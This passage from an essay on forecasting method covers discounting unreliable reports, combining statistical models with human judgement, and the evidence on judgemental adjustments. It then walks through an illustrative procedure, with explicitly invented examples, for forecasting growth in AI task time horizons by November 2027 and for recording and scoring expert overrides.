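The report multiplies the forecaster's odds by 0.74 / 0.26 ≈ 2.8, instead of the 9 she would use if she took it at face value. If she had given the claim a 20% chance before the report, she should now give it 42% rather than 69%.

A more striking report adds little if it may be worthless. Even if a genuine report would prove the claim, a 40% chance that the report is worthless means it can multiply the odds of the claim by at most 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A forecaster who wants to learn more should therefore check the source before looking for more dramatic claims.

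Treating worthless evidence as a coin toss may give announcements too much weight. If a company would announce a success whenever its evidence was worthless, the factor falls to 0.94 / 0.46 ≈ 2.0. Reports that share a source should also count for less than independent ones. Two independent reports like the one in the example would multiply the odds by 2.8 × 2.8 ≈ 8.1, but two from a single source that is either reliable both times or worthless both times would multiply them by only about 5.5.

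### Half model, half manager

Some of the best evidence on combining judgement with a model comes from business forecasting. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five situations in which managers and statistical models predicted the same outcomes. Combining the two always did better than using either alone. On average, it raised R², the share of variation in outcomes that the forecasts explained, by 0.09 over the better single source, a gain of 16%. They also assessed a simple rule that weights the model and the manager equally.

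The managers must have contributed something the models missed, since adding noise to a model wouldn't improve its predictions on new data. This is consistent with Goldberg's finding that formulas beat the clinicians they imitated, because Blattberg and Hoch combined people with models instead of replacing one with the other.

Companies more often let people adjust a statistical forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments helped much more often than upward ones.

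*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on these companies, gives detailed figures for three manufacturers and a retailer. The table shows average errors as a percentage of actual sales.

| Adjustment | In the wrong direction | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 34.4% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 28.3% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
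| Retailer, upward | 50.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, downward | 20.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

The manufacturers' upward adjustments slightly reduced the median error, but a few very large mistakes caused much of the loss of accuracy. At the retailer, staff often confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock, which probably explains much of the bias.

An adjustment reduces a forecast's error if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as it needs to be. So if the direction is right, a small adjustment is safer than a large one. Fildes and colleagues tested this on later data by halving every adjustment. Among the manufacturers, halving cut the average error of forecasts adjusted upward from 42.5% to 38.1%, but raised the average error of forecasts adjusted downward from 29.8% to 49.3%, because the downward adjustments had been about the right size or too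 small.

A correction fitted separately to past upward and downward adjustments worked better. It reduced the average error of both kinds of adjustment for both groups. Even after correction, though, the manufacturers' upward adjustments did no better than the unadjusted forecasts. Banning the smallest half of adjustments did not help.

Economic forecasters seem to adjust their models more successfully. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that judgemental adjustments to economic models improved accuracy more often than not, with significant exceptions.

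AI forecasters should score upward and downward adjustments separately rather than copy the rule that downward adjustments are better. In a sales department, a high forecast is usually the hopeful one, but an AI forecaster may hope for fast progress or fear it, and many past AI forecasts were too low.

### A procedure for an AI question

Take the forecaster who must say, in late November 2026, how capable AI systems will be in a year. With the invented trend and panel from the first example, she could proceed like this:

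1. She writes a question that someone else could settle, such as how many times METR's highest published 50% time horizon will have doubled by 30 November 2027. She names the starting figure and says what will count if METR changes its tasks or stops publishing.

2. She records the trend's forecast before asking anyone's opinion. METR's January data give 1.9, 2.8 or 4.1 doublings a year, depending on the starting year. Their average is 2.9, close to the invented trend's 3. Wang and colleagues note that combining methods that adapt at different speeds helps when a pattern may change. She corrects for lag only if the question is about what companies have now, and checks that the trend would have beaten a forecast of no change in the past. The retailer's statistical system failed that test.

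3. She asks experts for a median and a 90% range before they see the trend or one another's answers. She groups people who rely on the same evidence and takes one median per group. Here there is a single group, with a median of 1.5 doublings.

4. She corrects for known bias, but only halfway if the record is short. This raises the panel's forecast from 1.5 to 2.

5. She starts with equal weights and departs from them only if one source has clearly smaller errors. In that case she uses 1/s² and no negative weights. With a weight of 0.69 on the trend, the forecast is 0.69 × 3 + 0.31 × 2 ≈ 2.7 doublings.

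6. She adds a range that takes account of the correlation. If the errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 0.75, an 80% range runs from about 1.7 to 3.7 doublings. Starting from one work week, that means a time horizon of roughly 3 to 13 weeks, with about a 20% chance that it exceeds ten. If she estimated the typical errors from published scores, they already include measurement noise, and she shouldn't add it again.

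7. She updates on reports that neither the trend nor the panel has taken into account. If the unreliable report in the earlier example claimed that the horizon would exceed ten weeks, it would raise her probability from 20% to 42%.

### Overriding the trend

An expert may then override the forecast if she knows a specific fact that its inputs leave out, like the professor's broken leg. She has to say which way the fact moves the forecast, by how much, and how likely it is to be true. A feeling that progress can't continue at this pace isn't grounds for an override, but she can give that opinion as a member of the panel, where it will get the weight assigned to the panel.

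A useful record keeps the forecast from before the override as well as the one after it:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Question | Doublings by 30 November 2027 |
| Date of the override | 1 December 2026 |
| Forecast before | 2.7 |
| Fact | The leading company has postponed its next model until 2028 |
| Why the forecast misses it | The trend uses only published scores, and the panel answered before the news |
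| Chance that the fact is true | 75% |
| Effect if true | 0.8 doublings fewer |
| Forecast after | 2.7 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2.1 |
| Result, added later | 2.2 doublings, so the override cut the error from 0.5 to 0.1 |

One successful override is weak evidence that a forecaster's overrides improve forecasts. If each override were equally likely to help or hurt, at least 14 out of 20 would still help about 6% of the time, and at least 15 would help about 2% of the time. Overrides that depend on the same fact should count as one. The forecaster should also track the average change in error, because one large mistake can cancel many small improvements.

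A forecaster may make only a few overrides a year, so it helps if colleagues keep their records in the same form. Fildes and colleagues found that three of the four companies they studied had software for recording why forecasts were adjusted, but staff used it so haphazardly that they couldn't explain past adjustments from their notes. The researchers recommend choosing reasons from a standard list.

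Keeping score may not be enough to change behaviour. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making harmful adjustments even when a display showed that these were costing them money. The forecaster can guard against this by deciding in advance how her record will determine the share of each override she applies. She might apply half of each override until 20 have been scored, and then switch to the fraction that would have given the smallest errors. She would calculate that fraction separately for upward and downward overrides.
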